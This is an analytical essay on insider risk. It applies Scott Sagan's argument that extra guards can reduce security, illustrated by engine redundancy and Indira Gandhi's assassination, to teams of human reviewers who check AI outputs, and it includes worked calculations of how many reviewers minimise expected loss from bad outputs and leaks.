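# How adding guards or reviewers adds insider risk

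## Sagan's argument that more guards can mean less security

An insider is a person with authorised access who can do harm through it, whether deliberately, carelessly, or because someone has coerced or deceived them. Bank clerks and night watchmen with keys are both insiders. Organisations usually hire guards, auditors and inspectors to protect against insiders, but these people need access too, so each new hire is also a new insider. The political scientist Scott Sagan developed this argument for nuclear sites in 2004. The same reasoning applies to reviewers, the people who check an AI system's outputs, conversations or actions and can approve, block, rate or report them.

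After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States began emergency efforts to put more security forces at its nuclear facilities, and experts testifying to Congress pressed for more guards and patrols. Sagan (2004) answered them in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, published in *Risk Analysis*. In the abstract, Sagan acknowledges that leaders must be seen to act after a disaster, even while its causes are uncertain and the right response is therefore unclear. Adding guards was the simplest and most tempting option, but he thought it could increase the danger it was meant to reduce.

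### The case for redundancy

Redundancy means having more than one component or person able to do the same job, so that one failure is not fatal. Jonathan Bendor, a scholar of government quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, explained the benefit with a car that has two brake circuits, each able to stop it alone. If each circuit fails 10% of the time, both fail together 10% of 10% of the time, or 1%. A third circuit lowers the figure to 0.1%. Each extra circuit divides the chance of all the brakes failing by ten, even though the circuits themselves are no better.

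Adding guards is appealing because any one guard can miss an intruder. If each guard misses one intruder in ten, independently of the others, three guards should all miss the same intruder one time in a thousand.

The multiplication is only valid if the failures are independent, meaning that one circuit's failure doesn't change the odds of the others failing. Suppose all the circuits draw fluid from one tank, which runs dry on 1% of trips. Two circuits now fail together on about 2% of trips and three on about 1.1%, and adding more circuits can't bring the rate below 1%. The dry tank is a common-mode failure, a single fault that defeats all the supposedly independent safeguards at once.

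People who check each other's work can also fail from a shared cause. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* gives the example of a clinic that adds a second physicist's check of each treatment plan. If the clinic is too busy, both physicists work under the same time pressure and may miss the same critical item. The space shuttle *Challenger* had two O-rings sealing a joint in its rocket booster, the second as a backup for the first. The cold on the morning of the launch in January 1986 made both less resilient.

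### When the added part brings the fault

Sagan's first objection is that redundancy can make a system more dangerous, which is a stronger claim than that a shared problem, such as an empty tank or cold weather, limits how much backups help. In a passage that Farnam Street reproduces, he writes that "adding extra components can inadvertently create a catastrophic common-mode error". The new component introduces the fault, so the risk of such a fault grows with every component added. Farnam Street gives the example of the Fermi nuclear reactor, where an emergency safety device broke off and blocked the flow of coolant to the core.

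Sagan's example is the number of engines on a jumbo jet. An additional engine may keep the aircraft flying when the others have stopped, but it may also blow up or start a fire that destroys the other engines and the aircraft. A designer has to weigh these possibilities. The following numbers are illustrative, and real engines are far more reliable. Suppose that each engine stops on 1 flight in 100, that it explodes and destroys the aircraft on 2 flights in 10,000, and that one working engine is enough to land safely.

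| Engines | All engines stop | At least one explodes | Aircraft lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.02% | 1.02% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 4 | 0.000001% | 0.08% | 0.08% |

The second engine cuts the chance of losing all power by 0.99 percentage points and adds only 0.02 points of explosion risk. The third adds the same 0.02 points but can cut the chance of losing all power by at most 0.01 points, because the chance that both of the first two stop is only 0.01%. Each engine after the second therefore makes the aircraft slightly less safe. The benefit shrinks a hundredfold with every engine while the added explosion risk stays the same, so there is a best number of engines, in this case two.

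The best number of engines is lower when each engine is more reliable. If each stopped on 1 flight in 10, with the explosion rate unchanged, the best number would be four. According to Sagan, Boeing used this kind of analysis for the 777 and concluded that, with modern jet engines, two would give a lower risk of serious accidents than three or more.

Sagan's own illustration assumes, for the sake of example, that 40% of engine failures take out all the other engines, compared with about 2% in the table above. With that share and a total failure rate of 1 in 100 per engine, the aircraft is lost on 1% of flights with one engine, 0.8% with two, 1.2% with three and 1.6% with four. Three engines are therefore more dangerous than one. With the table's milder numbers, it would take around fifty engines to be more dangerous than one. "Too many" can thus mean more than the best number, or so many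 that a single component would have been safer. How many engines it takes to reach either point depends heavily on the share of failures that are catastrophic.

A United Airlines flight in July 1989 showed the difference between the two kinds of failure. The DC-10's tail engine exploded, and the two wing engines still supplied plenty of thrust. But shrapnel cut through all three hydraulic systems, and the crew could no longer steer the aircraft normally. Each hydraulic system had its own pumps, power sources and fluid, and the industry had considered a triple failure impossible. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004), a short commentary on Sagan's article by the design writer Don Norman, uses the DC-10's hydraulic lines as its classic case of a common-mode problem.

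### From engines to guards

A colleague can make up for a guard who falls asleep or looks the wrong way. But a guard who is working for the attackers can open the gate, describe the patrol routes, or shoot the other guards. Hiring more guards makes it less likely that everyone overlooks an intruder, but more likely that at least one guard is a traitor. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities.

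Sagan illustrates this with the killing of Indira Gandhi, the prime minister of India. In June 1984 the Indian army attacked Sikh separatists who had taken over the Golden Temple in Amritsar, the holiest Sikh shrine. Death threats against Gandhi and her family followed, and officials posted extra security staff at her residence. H. D. Pillai, the officer in charge of her personal security, said afterwards that the reorganisation was meant to stop an attack from outside, and that he and his colleagues had not foreseen an attempt from within the house. Other officials had suggested moving the Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter. Gandhi refused, asking how she could claim to be secular if people of one community had to leave her house.

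On 31 October 1984 two of Indira Gandhi's Sikh guards shot her dead. One of them, Beant Singh, was a long-standing bodyguard and her personal favourite. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *How security faltered in Gandhi slaying*, he had been in the inner circle at the residence since January 1982. Two months before the killing, a journalist asked Gandhi whether she could still trust Sikh guards. She glanced at Beant Singh, who was passing, and reportedly replied that with Sikhs like him around her she had nothing to fear. The other guard, Satwant Singh, who stood facing him across the gate on the morning of the killing, was a newly added constable she did not know.

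The case does show that the danger is real. Officials enlarged Gandhi's guard to protect her, and one of the people they placed near her helped to kill her. The other guards were there to watch for threats from outside, and they came running only after the two men had finished shooting and dropped their weapons.

The case is much weaker evidence that enlarging the guard caused Gandhi's death. Beant Singh already had his place beside her and would have had it without the reinforcement, and he fired first. According to EBSCO's *Satwant Singh*, he shot her five times with his revolver while Satwant Singh stood stunned, and Satwant Singh opened fire only when Beant Singh told him to shoot. Without Satwant Singh, the new guard, she might very well have died that morning anyway.

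It is less clear how the two came to be there together. In *Insider Threats* (2017), a panel at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), Sagan said that one of the added guards was Beant Singh's cousin and that the two men conspired to get onto the same detail. If so, adding guards gave Beant Singh a partner he could not otherwise have had. But the 2014 guide mentions no family tie. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gandhi Slaying Report Stirs Furor*, an official inquiry found that one of Gandhi's aides had been instrumental in reposting both killers as her bodyguards some months before. The aide declined to comment on that report, and the government publicly blamed only the two guards and one associate. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the Monitor's account, which dates Beant Singh's return to January 1982.

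Gandhi's assassination is also a single case, so it can't show how often adding guards backfires. Sagan picked it because it went wrong, and nobody has a matching list of the times an extra bodyguard deterred an assassin. The crackdown at Amritsar also gave men who were already on the staff a motive they may not have had when they joined. The proposal that would have kept Beant Singh away from Gandhi concerned who could get near her, not how many guards she had. She rejected it because it would have excluded every loyal Sikh guard on account of his religion.

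### A warning, with two more objections

Sagan's second objection is "social shirking", in which people relax because they know others are also checking. Norman suspects it played a part in the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which more than 100 people had reviewed and which apparently had switches installed upside down. Sagan's third objection is overcompensation, in which leaders take more risk because they feel protected. For example, the managers who had wanted to postpone the *Challenger* launch changed their minds after an official reminded them of the backup O-ring.

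*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) puts all three objections into a computer simulation of a generic guarded site, where officials hire guards whenever security seems lower than they want. The number of infiltrators is the number of guards multiplied by the chance that any one of them is an infiltrator, and that chance rises when there are more guards than the site can supervise. Security improves at first but falls before it reaches the target, so officials hire even more guards. Shirking wastes effort and makes the infiltration problem worse. Overcompensation alone does not make the system backfire, but it leaves the site in a state where infiltration easily could.

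Most of the model's assumptions come from Sagan, and it includes no data on how real guards behaved, so it is not an empirical test of his argument. It does make explicit a condition that the engine example leaves out. In the simulation, the damage depends heavily on whether supervision stays constant while the guard force grows, and an organisation can choose to expand both.

Ghaffarzadegan also mentions that another commentator, Apostolakis, doubts whether additional guards count as redundancy. A car's brake circuits are redundant because either one can stop the car. One guard facing a squad of armed attackers cannot necessarily do the whole force's job, and in that case the tenth guard is less a backup for the other nine than part of a single system. This objection seems right, and it weakens the analogy between guards and engines. It applies less to reviewers, because one attentive person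 reading a bad output can often stop it without help.

Sagan claimed less than his title might suggest. In a reply in the same issue, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) noted that Sagan had given a warning and had not said that guard forces should never grow. Sagan's aircraft example is consistent with this, since a second engine is usually well worth having. At the Stanford panel in 2017, Sagan called the exchange with Bunn "more theoretical" and said it had made both of them realise that good empirical work on insider threats was missing. They later edited a book of case studies.

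### Why a reviewer is an insider

A reviewer of AI outputs is an insider in the same sense as a guard. Guards need access to the building and reviewers need access to the conversations, and that access lets them do harm. A reviewer can copy what is on the screen. A reviewer with the power to block harmful outputs can also let one through, or block a harmless one.

Insiders can cause harm without having bad character. Bunn and Sagan describe a 2004 robbery at the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where the vault would open only if two managers worked together. The thieves kidnapped the families of two managers, forced the managers to help, and got away with £26 million. A background check would not have protected the bank, because even honest people will act to save their families. Reviewers can come under the same kind of pressure. They can also be fooled by a forged request from a supposed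 colleague, or leave a confidential transcript where others can read it.

Both ways an engine can fail have counterparts in review. When an honest reviewer misses a harmful output, a second reviewer may still catch it, so redundancy works as Bendor described. But once one reviewer has leaked confidential material to an outsider, it doesn't matter how many others kept it secret, and every additional person with access is another who could leak it. With approvals, the outcome depends on how many reviewers must sign. If one signature is enough to release an output, one corrupt reviewer can release a harmful one. If everyone has to sign, a corrupt reviewer can still hold up good outputs, but needs an accomplice or someone else's mistake to release a harmful one.

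## Calculating what one more reviewer adds and what it risks

A compromised reviewer (one who acts as a harmful insider) can leak the material under review, pass a bad output or block a good one. These harms grow at different rates as the team gets larger, so each needs its own formula. The formulas use *n* for the number of reviewers. The compromise rate *q* is the probability that a given reviewer is compromised during a stated period, such as a year. The miss rate *m* is the probability that an honest reviewer passes an output that review should have stopped.

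### How each harm grows

One leaker is enough for a leak. Each reviewer gets through the year without doing harm with probability 1 − *q*, and all of them do so with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one compromised reviewer is therefore

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q* is 1% a year, the chance that at least one member is compromised is 4.9% for a team of 5, 9.6% for 10 and 63% for 100. The chance grows almost in proportion to team size at first, then more slowly, because a large team probably already has a compromised member.

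The risk also grows over time. Ten reviewers who stay for five years have about a 40% chance of including at least one who does harm. For a team that changes size, Grimes's *Correction* (2016) to his model of how conspiracies come to light gives a more general formula. If *H* is the sum of the leak rates of everyone with access over the whole period, the chance of a leak is 1 − e^(−*H*). A team of ten for two years and twenty for the next three has an *H* of 0.8 and a 55% chance of a leak. According to the University of Oxford, the model counts people who leak by mistake as well as whistleblowers, so it suits reviewers too.

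For bad outputs, suppose that every reviewer has to approve an output before its release. A bad output gets past one reviewer if that person is compromised, or is honest and misses it. The probability of this is

*a* = *q* + (1 − *q*)*m*

and the probability that it gets past all of them is *a*ⁿ. If *m* is 20% and *q* is 1%, *a* is 20.8%, nearly all of it honest error.

The same rule blocks more good outputs as reviewers are added, because a single refusal stops an output. If honest reviewers wrongly refuse a share *f* of good outputs and compromised ones refuse everything, the share blocked is 1 − [(1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)]ⁿ. The table assumes *f* is 5%.

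| Reviewers | At least one is compromised | Bad output passes | Good output blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 20.8% | 6% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 4.3% | 12% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 0.9% | 17% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.04% | 26% |

If one approval were enough, the trends in the last two columns would reverse. Three reviewers would let through about half of the bad outputs and block almost none of the good ones. The risk of a leak is the same under either rule.

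### When to add a reviewer

An organisation should add a reviewer when doing so reduces the expected loss from bad outputs by more than the reviewer's pay plus the added expected loss from leaks. The Belfer Center's *Why Security Fails* recommends a similar approach, the "Marginal Technique", which is to look for the combination of security measures that leaves the least risk instead of trying to certify that security is adequate.

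Let *B* be the yearly loss from bad outputs if nobody checks them, and *L* the loss if the material leaks. Going from *n* reviewers to *n* + 1 is worthwhile if

*B* × *a*ⁿ × (1 − *a*) > *L* × *q* × (1 − *q*)ⁿ + pay

The left side is small when *n* is large because the new reviewer can help only with outputs that got past everyone else. On the right side, the new reviewer adds to the leak risk only if none of the others would have leaked, which is likely in a small team.

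Suppose an invented organisation would lose $10m a year if it checked nothing and $50m if its material leaked. As before, *m* is 20% and *q* is 1%. The table gives its expected yearly losses, not counting pay.

| Reviewers | Bad outputs | Leaks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.00m | $0 | $10.00m |
| 1 | $2.08m | $0.50m | $2.58m |
| 2 | $0.43m | $1.00m | $1.43m |
| 3 | $0.09m | $1.49m | $1.58m |
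| 4 | $0.02m | $1.97m | $1.99m |

Two reviewers are best. The second saves $1.65m in bad outputs and adds $0.50m in leak risk, so hiring that person is worthwhile if they are paid less than $1.15m a year. The third saves $0.34m and adds $0.49m, which is a net loss even if that reviewer works for free. Each reviewer saves about a fifth as much as the one before, while the added leak risk hardly changes.

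The third reviewer becomes worthwhile only if the compromise rate is below about 0.68%. The other break-even points, again before pay, are far apart:

| Compromise rate per year | Best number of reviewers |
|---|---|
| Below 0.13% | 4 or more |
| 0.13% to 0.68% | 3 |
| 0.68% to 3.7% | 2 |
| 3.7% to 13.8% | 1 |
| Above 13.8% | 0 |

Real compromise rates are hard to measure, but two reviewers are best across a fivefold range of rates, so a rough estimate may be enough for an organisation to choose well.

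The cost of a leak matters as much as its probability. At a compromise rate of 1%, the third reviewer would be worthwhile if a leak cost less than about $35m, and an organisation might bring the cost below that by redacting what the reviewers see. The second reviewer would be worthwhile as long as a leak cost less than about $166m.

### A shared blind spot

Reviewers who took the same training and follow the same guidelines may all miss the same kind of bad output. Multiplying their individual miss rates then underestimates how often the whole team will miss it.

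Suppose that every honest reviewer misses the same 10% of bad outputs, while each one's overall miss rate stays at 20%. The miss rate on the remaining 90% must then be about 11%. Allowing for the 1% chance of compromise, each reviewer passes 12% of those remaining outputs, and the share of all bad outputs that gets past *n* reviewers is

10% + 90% × 0.12ⁿ

One reviewer still passes 20.8%, but two now pass 11.3% and three pass 10.2%. The second reviewer's benefit falls from $1.65m to $0.95m, and the third's from $0.34m to $0.11m. The total expected loss is now $2.58m with one reviewer, $2.12m with two and $2.50m with three. Two reviewers are still best, but the second is now worth paying at most $0.46m.

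However many reviewers this organisation hires, it will lose $1m a year to the blind spot. A second reviewer whose misses were independent of the first's would still save the full $1.65m, so it can be worth paying more for someone with a different background. If an attacker finds out about the blind spot, far more than 10% of the bad outputs may fall into it.

Nuclear engineers have a standard way to put a number on this kind of dependence. Their method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), comes from Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. Applied to two reviewers, it makes the chance that the second misses something the first has missed

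*d* + (1 − *d*)*m*

where *d* is the degree of dependence. At 0% the two reviewers' misses are unrelated, and at 100% the second always misses what the first missed. THERP uses five fixed levels, which would change the value of the second reviewer in the example as follows.

| Dependence | *d* | Second also misses | Second reviewer saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | 20% | $1.65m |
| Low | 5% | 24% | $1.57m |
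| Moderate | 14.3% | 31% | $1.42m |
| High | 50% | 60% | $0.86m |
| Complete | 100% | 100% | $0.08m |

The blind spot above is close to "high" dependence, since an honest second reviewer would miss 56% of what an honest first reviewer missed. Even under complete dependence, the second reviewer saves a little by stopping bad outputs that a compromised colleague has approved. If the second reviewer misses more than about 79% of what the first missed, the saving is smaller than the $0.50m of added leak risk.

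These levels are conventions, and their values are not measurements. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the handbook gave no documented basis for them, and that engineers have nevertheless used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park worked out how to estimate *d* from counts of failures. For reviewers, the formula is

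*d* = (share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also missed − *m*) ÷ (1 − *m*)

If the first reviewer missed 50 test outputs and the second missed 28 of those 50, the share is 56% and *d* is 45%.

Yang and Park tried their formula on student operators starting up a simulated nuclear reactor. Across eight pairs of actions, the estimates ran from 20% to 100%. These are far from independence, but each is based on 12 to 16 trials and only one or two double failures. The same student performed both actions in a pair, so the results don't measure how strongly two people's misses depend on each other.

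People may also check less carefully when they trust whoever did the work. Swain and Guttmann consider a supervisor who tells an operator to reopen a valve. If the operator forgets, they estimate a 90% chance that the supervisor will still believe the job was done, because people so rarely fail to carry out a single spoken instruction that supervisors seldom check. They advise giving no credit for this kind of supervision in a safety analysis. In the example, a second reviewer who missed 90% of what the first missed would save only $0.28m, less than the added leak risk. The 90% is Swain and Guttmann's own judgement about a hypothetical case, and a reviewer whose whole job is to look for bad outputs should do better.

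Hospitals have more direct experience with double checks, since a second person often checks a drug before a patient receives it. The consultancy Human Reliability (2024) summarises a 2020 systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, which found insufficient evidence that double checking led to fewer medication errors than single checking. The review did not show that double checks don't work. One possible reason for the unclear results is that many second checkers are "primed", meaning they hear the first person's answer before forming their own. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) notes that double checks may never be truly independent in real settings, however a hospital defines them. An organisation that assumes zero dependence between its reviewers is therefore probably being optimistic.

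Very low miss rates for a whole team are especially suspect. Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016) discuss the minimum values that nuclear risk analysts use when they multiply several human error rates together. The minimum may originally have been meant to make analysts who got a lower number look for a dependence they had overlooked, but many people have since read it as a hard limit. The 0.04% for five reviewers in the first table should prompt the same search.

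### Reviewers per item and the size of the pool

So far the same few people have reviewed everything, and nobody else has had access. In a larger operation, three people might review each item while hundreds belong to the reviewer pool, meaning everyone with access to the material. The number of reviewers per item determines how many bad outputs get through, while the risk of a leak depends on the size of the pool and how much each person in it can open.

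Take 10,000 items with three views each, and a compromise rate of 1%.

| | Pool of 30 | Pool of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Items each person reviews | 1,000 | 100 |
| Chance of at least one compromised reviewer | 26% | 95% |
| Expected item exposures if people see only their own items | 300 | 300 |
| Expected items exposed if everyone can open everything | 2,600 | 9,500 |

If reviewers see only their own items, the size of the pool doesn't change the expected number of exposures. The larger pool has ten times as many compromised reviewers on average, but each of them sees a tenth as many items. With open access, a single compromised reviewer exposes all 10,000 items, so the larger pool is much worse.

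The two pools can still differ in risk when access is restricted. The pool of 30 has a 74% chance of exposing nothing, but a compromised reviewer in it would have seen 1,000 items. The pool of 300 will almost certainly have a few compromised reviewers, who have each seen 100 items. The smaller pool is safer if leaking any single item does most of the damage, as when every item contains the same trade secret, while the larger pool is safer if small leaks are tolerable but a big one would be a disaster.

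Open access can make review worse than no review. If the pool of 30 can open everything and a leak costs $50m, the expected leak loss is $13m a year, more than the $10m that the example organisation would lose by checking nothing. If people see only their own items and damage is proportional to the number of items leaked, the expected leak loss falls to about $1.5m a year, the same as for a team of three who see everything.

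The risk from an extra review also depends on whether a new person does it or someone who already has access. If someone who can already open every item gives each one a third look, the leak risk doesn't rise, so the $0.34m saved only has to cover the cost of that person's time. For the same reason, a new reviewer adds little risk when many people already have access. If 200 engineers can already open the material and each has a compromise rate of 1%, a leak is 87% likely without the third reviewer, who adds only $0.07m to the expected loss. The third reviewer would then be worth hiring at a low enough wage, but removing the engineers' access would save far more, about $42m a year.

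### When other assumptions fail

The example holds the miss rate at 20% however many reviewers there are, which leaves out Sagan's social shirking, where people relax because others are also checking. Shirking usually makes an extra reviewer less useful, but how much less depends on an untested assumption. In Bunn's description of Sagan's model, a single guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn instead multiplies every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for each guard added, and the force never collapses. With a multiplier of 0.95, the force soon becomes almost 100% effective and stays there as it grows. Bunn thinks multiplying is more plausible because so many sites employ large guard forces, and he notes that no public data show how strong the effect is.

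The same choice matters for reviewers who would each catch 80% of bad outputs alone. If each added colleague lowers that rate by 15 percentage points, a third reviewer slightly increases the share of bad outputs that gets through, from 12.7% to 12.9%, and also adds leak risk. If each added colleague multiplies the rate by 0.85, the third reviewer still saves $0.29m before counting leak risk. Two reviewers remain best in both cases. A larger team could instead raise catch rates by giving each person more time per item, and then the best number might be higher.

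The compromise rate is also fixed in the example. If that rate rises as the team grows, perhaps because the organisation hires in a hurry, the best number of reviewers falls.

The calculation also assumes, less obviously, that reviewers become compromised independently. If instead one outside group had a 1% chance of corrupting the whole team, whatever its size, adding people would leave the leak risk at 1%, and the third reviewer would save $0.32m at no cost except pay. A shared cause of compromise can therefore favour a larger team, unlike a shared cause of honest mistakes, which favours a smaller one. The larger team still wouldn't help in years when the group succeeded, because every reviewer would approve the bad outputs.

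The example also assumes that a compromised reviewer both leaks the material and approves every bad output. The approvals hardly matter in a small team, where honest misses are much more common. The leaking matters a great deal, because without it every added reviewer would reduce the total loss, and only the reviewers' pay would limit the size of the team.

Extra reviewers are less attractive once you count the good outputs they block. If honest reviewers wrongly refuse 5% of good outputs, and the good outputs are worth $10m a year in total, the third reviewer blocks another $0.53m worth, which is more than the $0.34m in losses from bad outputs that reviewer prevents.

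An expected-loss calculation counts a 1% chance of losing $50m the same as a certain loss of $0.5m. An organisation that would not survive a $50m leak should give leaks more weight than that, and may want fewer reviewers. If a bad output would ruin it instead, it has reason to want more reviewers.

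## Estimating how often trusted people steal, leak or sabotage

The worked example assumed a compromise rate of 1% a year. To measure a real rate, an organisation would divide the number of harmful insiders by the number of person-years of access (one person holding access for one year). Three harmful insiders among 200 people over five years would be 3 per 1,000 person-years, or 0.3% a year. Most published figures on insiders include only the number of harmful insiders, because nobody counted the colleagues who had the same access and did no harm.

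### Counts of known cases

Bunn and Sagan report that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Leonid Smirnov, for example, had worked for many years at the Luch plant in Podolsk, Russia, before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. In the other cases, someone took bulk material without anyone noticing the loss, and Bunn and Sagan infer that insiders did this too. According to the Nautilus Institute, nearly all the stolen weapons-usable material that authorities have seized appears to come from plants that process it in bulk. Workers there handle powders and liquids, and can remove a little at a time.

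This record of who commits thefts is a good reason to monitor staff as well as the perimeter. But we can't use it to estimate how often thefts happen, because insiders could be behind every theft whether one worker in a hundred stole or one in a million. The list of thefts is also probably incomplete, because it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

For sabotage, Bunn and Sagan cite a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) study that found 32 possibly deliberate acts of damage at 24 reactors and construction sites between 1974 and 1980, and attributed most of them to insiders. The 24 sites are only those that had an incident, so these numbers don't give a rate per site or per worker.

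Carnegie Mellon University's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) draws on a much larger collection of more than 3,000 insider incidents, but it has the same gap. The collection includes a case only if a court convicted the perpetrator or found them liable. This makes the cases dependable, but it leaves out every insider whose employer never found out or chose to dismiss them quietly rather than go to court. The collection is useful for learning how insiders operate, but it can't show how common insider incidents are because it doesn't count everyone who had access.

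### What the 41% figure measures

Bunn and Sagan attribute 41% of insider thefts to guards. That figure comes from *Insider Crime* (Hoffman, Meyer and colleagues, 1990), a RAND Corporation study for the US Department of Energy. Crimes against nuclear facilities were rare, so the researchers collected conventional crimes that resembled possible nuclear ones in at least one respect.

Hoffman and colleagues searched two older RAND databases, press reports and journals, and interviewed detectives and security managers. They started with 97 incidents but dropped 22, mostly because the public record was too thin or the case was unsolved. They dropped another 13 because the victims, most of them banks and armoured-car companies, would not cooperate. The remaining 62 range from a $7 million armoured-car robbery for a Puerto Rican separatist group to a department store housekeeper's theft of 343 dresses.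 They call the sample selective and warn against using it to make predictions.

The original figure covers crimes at guarded targets, a slightly wider category than thefts. The study doesn't give the count behind the percentage, but its separate tallies add up to 15 crimes involving guards, which implies about 37 guarded targets. One extra case would therefore change the figure by one or two percentage points.

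The larger problem is that 41% is a share of the crimes, which is easy to misread as the chance that a guard steals. Even comparing guards with other employees requires knowing how many of each there were, and the study has no staff numbers. The same 41% could mean any of the following.

| Guards as a share of staff | How often guards offended, per head |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 6 times as often as other staff |
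| 25% | About twice as often |
| 41% | Equally often |
| 60% | About half as often |

The last row quite possibly applies to part of the sample. Hoffman and colleagues note that guards make up most of the workforce at armoured-car companies, and at least eight of the 15 crimes involved armoured-car guards. An earlier RAND study put the guards' share at 36%, but this is not independent confirmation because the 1990 study drew on the same database.

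If guards did offend more often per head, the reason might be their access rather than their character. They can enter the rooms where the valuables are, and they usually control the alarms. A cashier with the same access might steal just as often. The distinction hardly matters to someone deciding whether to add a guard or a reviewer, because the new person will get the access too.

Rates from these workplaces also probably would not apply elsewhere. None of the organisations had security like a nuclear site's, and weak procedures helped the insider in 61% of the cases. The study does support the more modest conclusion that guards are a regular source of insider crime at the places they protect.

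### How long groups keep secrets

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) models how conspiracies come to light, and estimates a rate of exposure per person from three real secrets that insiders revealed. The first was PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA). The second was the Tuskegee experiment, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated after penicillin was known to cure it. The third was the use of unsound forensic methods at the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI).

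| Secret | Most people who could have known | Years until exposure | Estimated leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes used the lowest rate, about 4 in a million per person per year. For 30,000 people, that implies an 11% chance of a leak each year. His later correction doesn't affect this estimate, which assumes a constant group.

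That 11% comes from an assumption, not from observing how often secrets like PRISM come out. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of leaking by the time it did, and worked backwards. A 50% chance over six years is about 11% a year, whatever the size of the group. The headcount only determines how much of that risk the model assigns to each person.

For PRISM, Grimes counted the entire NSA workforce to get an estimate that favoured the conspirators. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that only hundreds of people, or even tens, may have been involved. The next table shows how much this changes the estimated rate, and the best number of reviewers at each rate in the worked example.

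| People who knew about PRISM | Leak rate per person per year | Best number of reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0.0004% | 4 or more |
| 300 | 0.04% | 4 or more |
| 30 | 0.4% | 3 |

Robbins also objects that the model uses no secrets that people have successfully kept. Grimes concedes that studying only exposed secrets might make the rate too high, but he thinks his generous headcounts more than offset this. He may be right, though three cases can't settle the question. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues that Grimes's argument doesn't succeed and that some types of conspiracy probably don't tend to fail. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, only converts the same rate to a weekly figure, so it isn't a second measurement.

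Even a perfect estimate would measure the wrong thing for most review teams, because all three secrets came out when someone made wrongdoing public. A reviewer who sells transcripts to a competitor wants to keep the sale secret, and a year with such a sale would count in the model as a year without a leak. This makes 4 in a million an unsafe compromise rate for the worked example.

### What a clean record can show

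An organisation can instead use its own history. If the compromise rate is *q*, the chance of getting through *N* person-years without an incident is (1 − *q*)ᴺ. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which a record this clean would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *q*)ᴺ = 0.05

When *N* is large, the solution is close to 3/*N*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The table applies this to three of the break-even rates from the worked example.

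| To show that the rate is below | Clean person-years needed | Time for a team of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | About 80 | 8 years |
| 0.68% | About 440 | 44 years |
| 0.13% | About 2,300 | 230 years |

A small team therefore learns very little from a clean record. Ten reviewers who finish their first year without an incident have shown only that their rate is probably below 26%, but in the worked example, any rate above 13.8% would make it better to have no reviewers at all. After a single incident, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/*N*, and showing a rate below 0.68% takes about 700 person-years.

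A larger organisation could collect 440 person-years by counting 220 people over two years. But this works only if those people have access similar to the reviewers' and could be paid about as much to misuse it. Good behaviour by staff who never saw the sensitive material is poor evidence of how reviewers with daily access will behave.

The calculation also assumes that the organisation notices every incident. If it notices only a share *s* of them, the upper limit rises to 3/(*sN*), and if it notices none, its record sets no useful limit. An organisation that notices one incident in five would need 2,200 person-years with no noticed incidents to show a rate below 0.68%.

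Incidents may well go undetected. In the RAND sample, 46% of the crimes went on for an extended period, and one insider who worked alone stole for ten years before anyone caught him. At a branch of the Federal Reserve Bank, 11 of the 16 employees in the coin department belonged to a ring that stole more than $60,000 over two years. Just before the audit that uncovered the ring, the department could have cited 32 person-years with no known thefts and claimed a rate below about 9%, even though 69% of its staff were thieves. The thieves were also working together, whereas the formula treats each person as an independent risk.

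Missing coins at least leave a shortfall for an auditor to find. A reviewer who photographs a transcript leaves the transcript where it was.

Researchers can overlook cases too. Hoffman and colleagues wrote in 1990 that, according to the public record, insiders had not played a critical role in any crime against a nuclear facility. But Bunn and Sagan describe an insider, Rodney Wilkinson, who set off explosives on the reactor vessel at South Africa's Koeberg nuclear plant in 1982, before the plant began operating. He was working with the African National Congress, which was then fighting apartheid.

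Finally, a clean record shows only how staff behaved under the conditions they faced. Most of Beant Singh's years as Indira Gandhi's bodyguard came before the army's attack at Amritsar. Similarly, reviewers who have never been offered a bribe haven't shown how they would respond to one.

### What background checks can and cannot do

An organisation that can't measure its compromise rate well can still try to lower it by screening the people it hires. Some of the RAND cases suggest screening helps. A full check could have revealed the criminal record of a museum guard who stole from the collection. A Texas company put a man in charge of computer security, and he planted a virus that wiped out 68,000 payroll records. His previous employer had also had problems with him and said it would not have recommended him.

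Four other insiders, who took part in crimes with outsiders, had passed careful screening at three organisations, including checks for criminal records. One had been employed for 17 years and may have changed a great deal since the check, but two had been employed for only three years.

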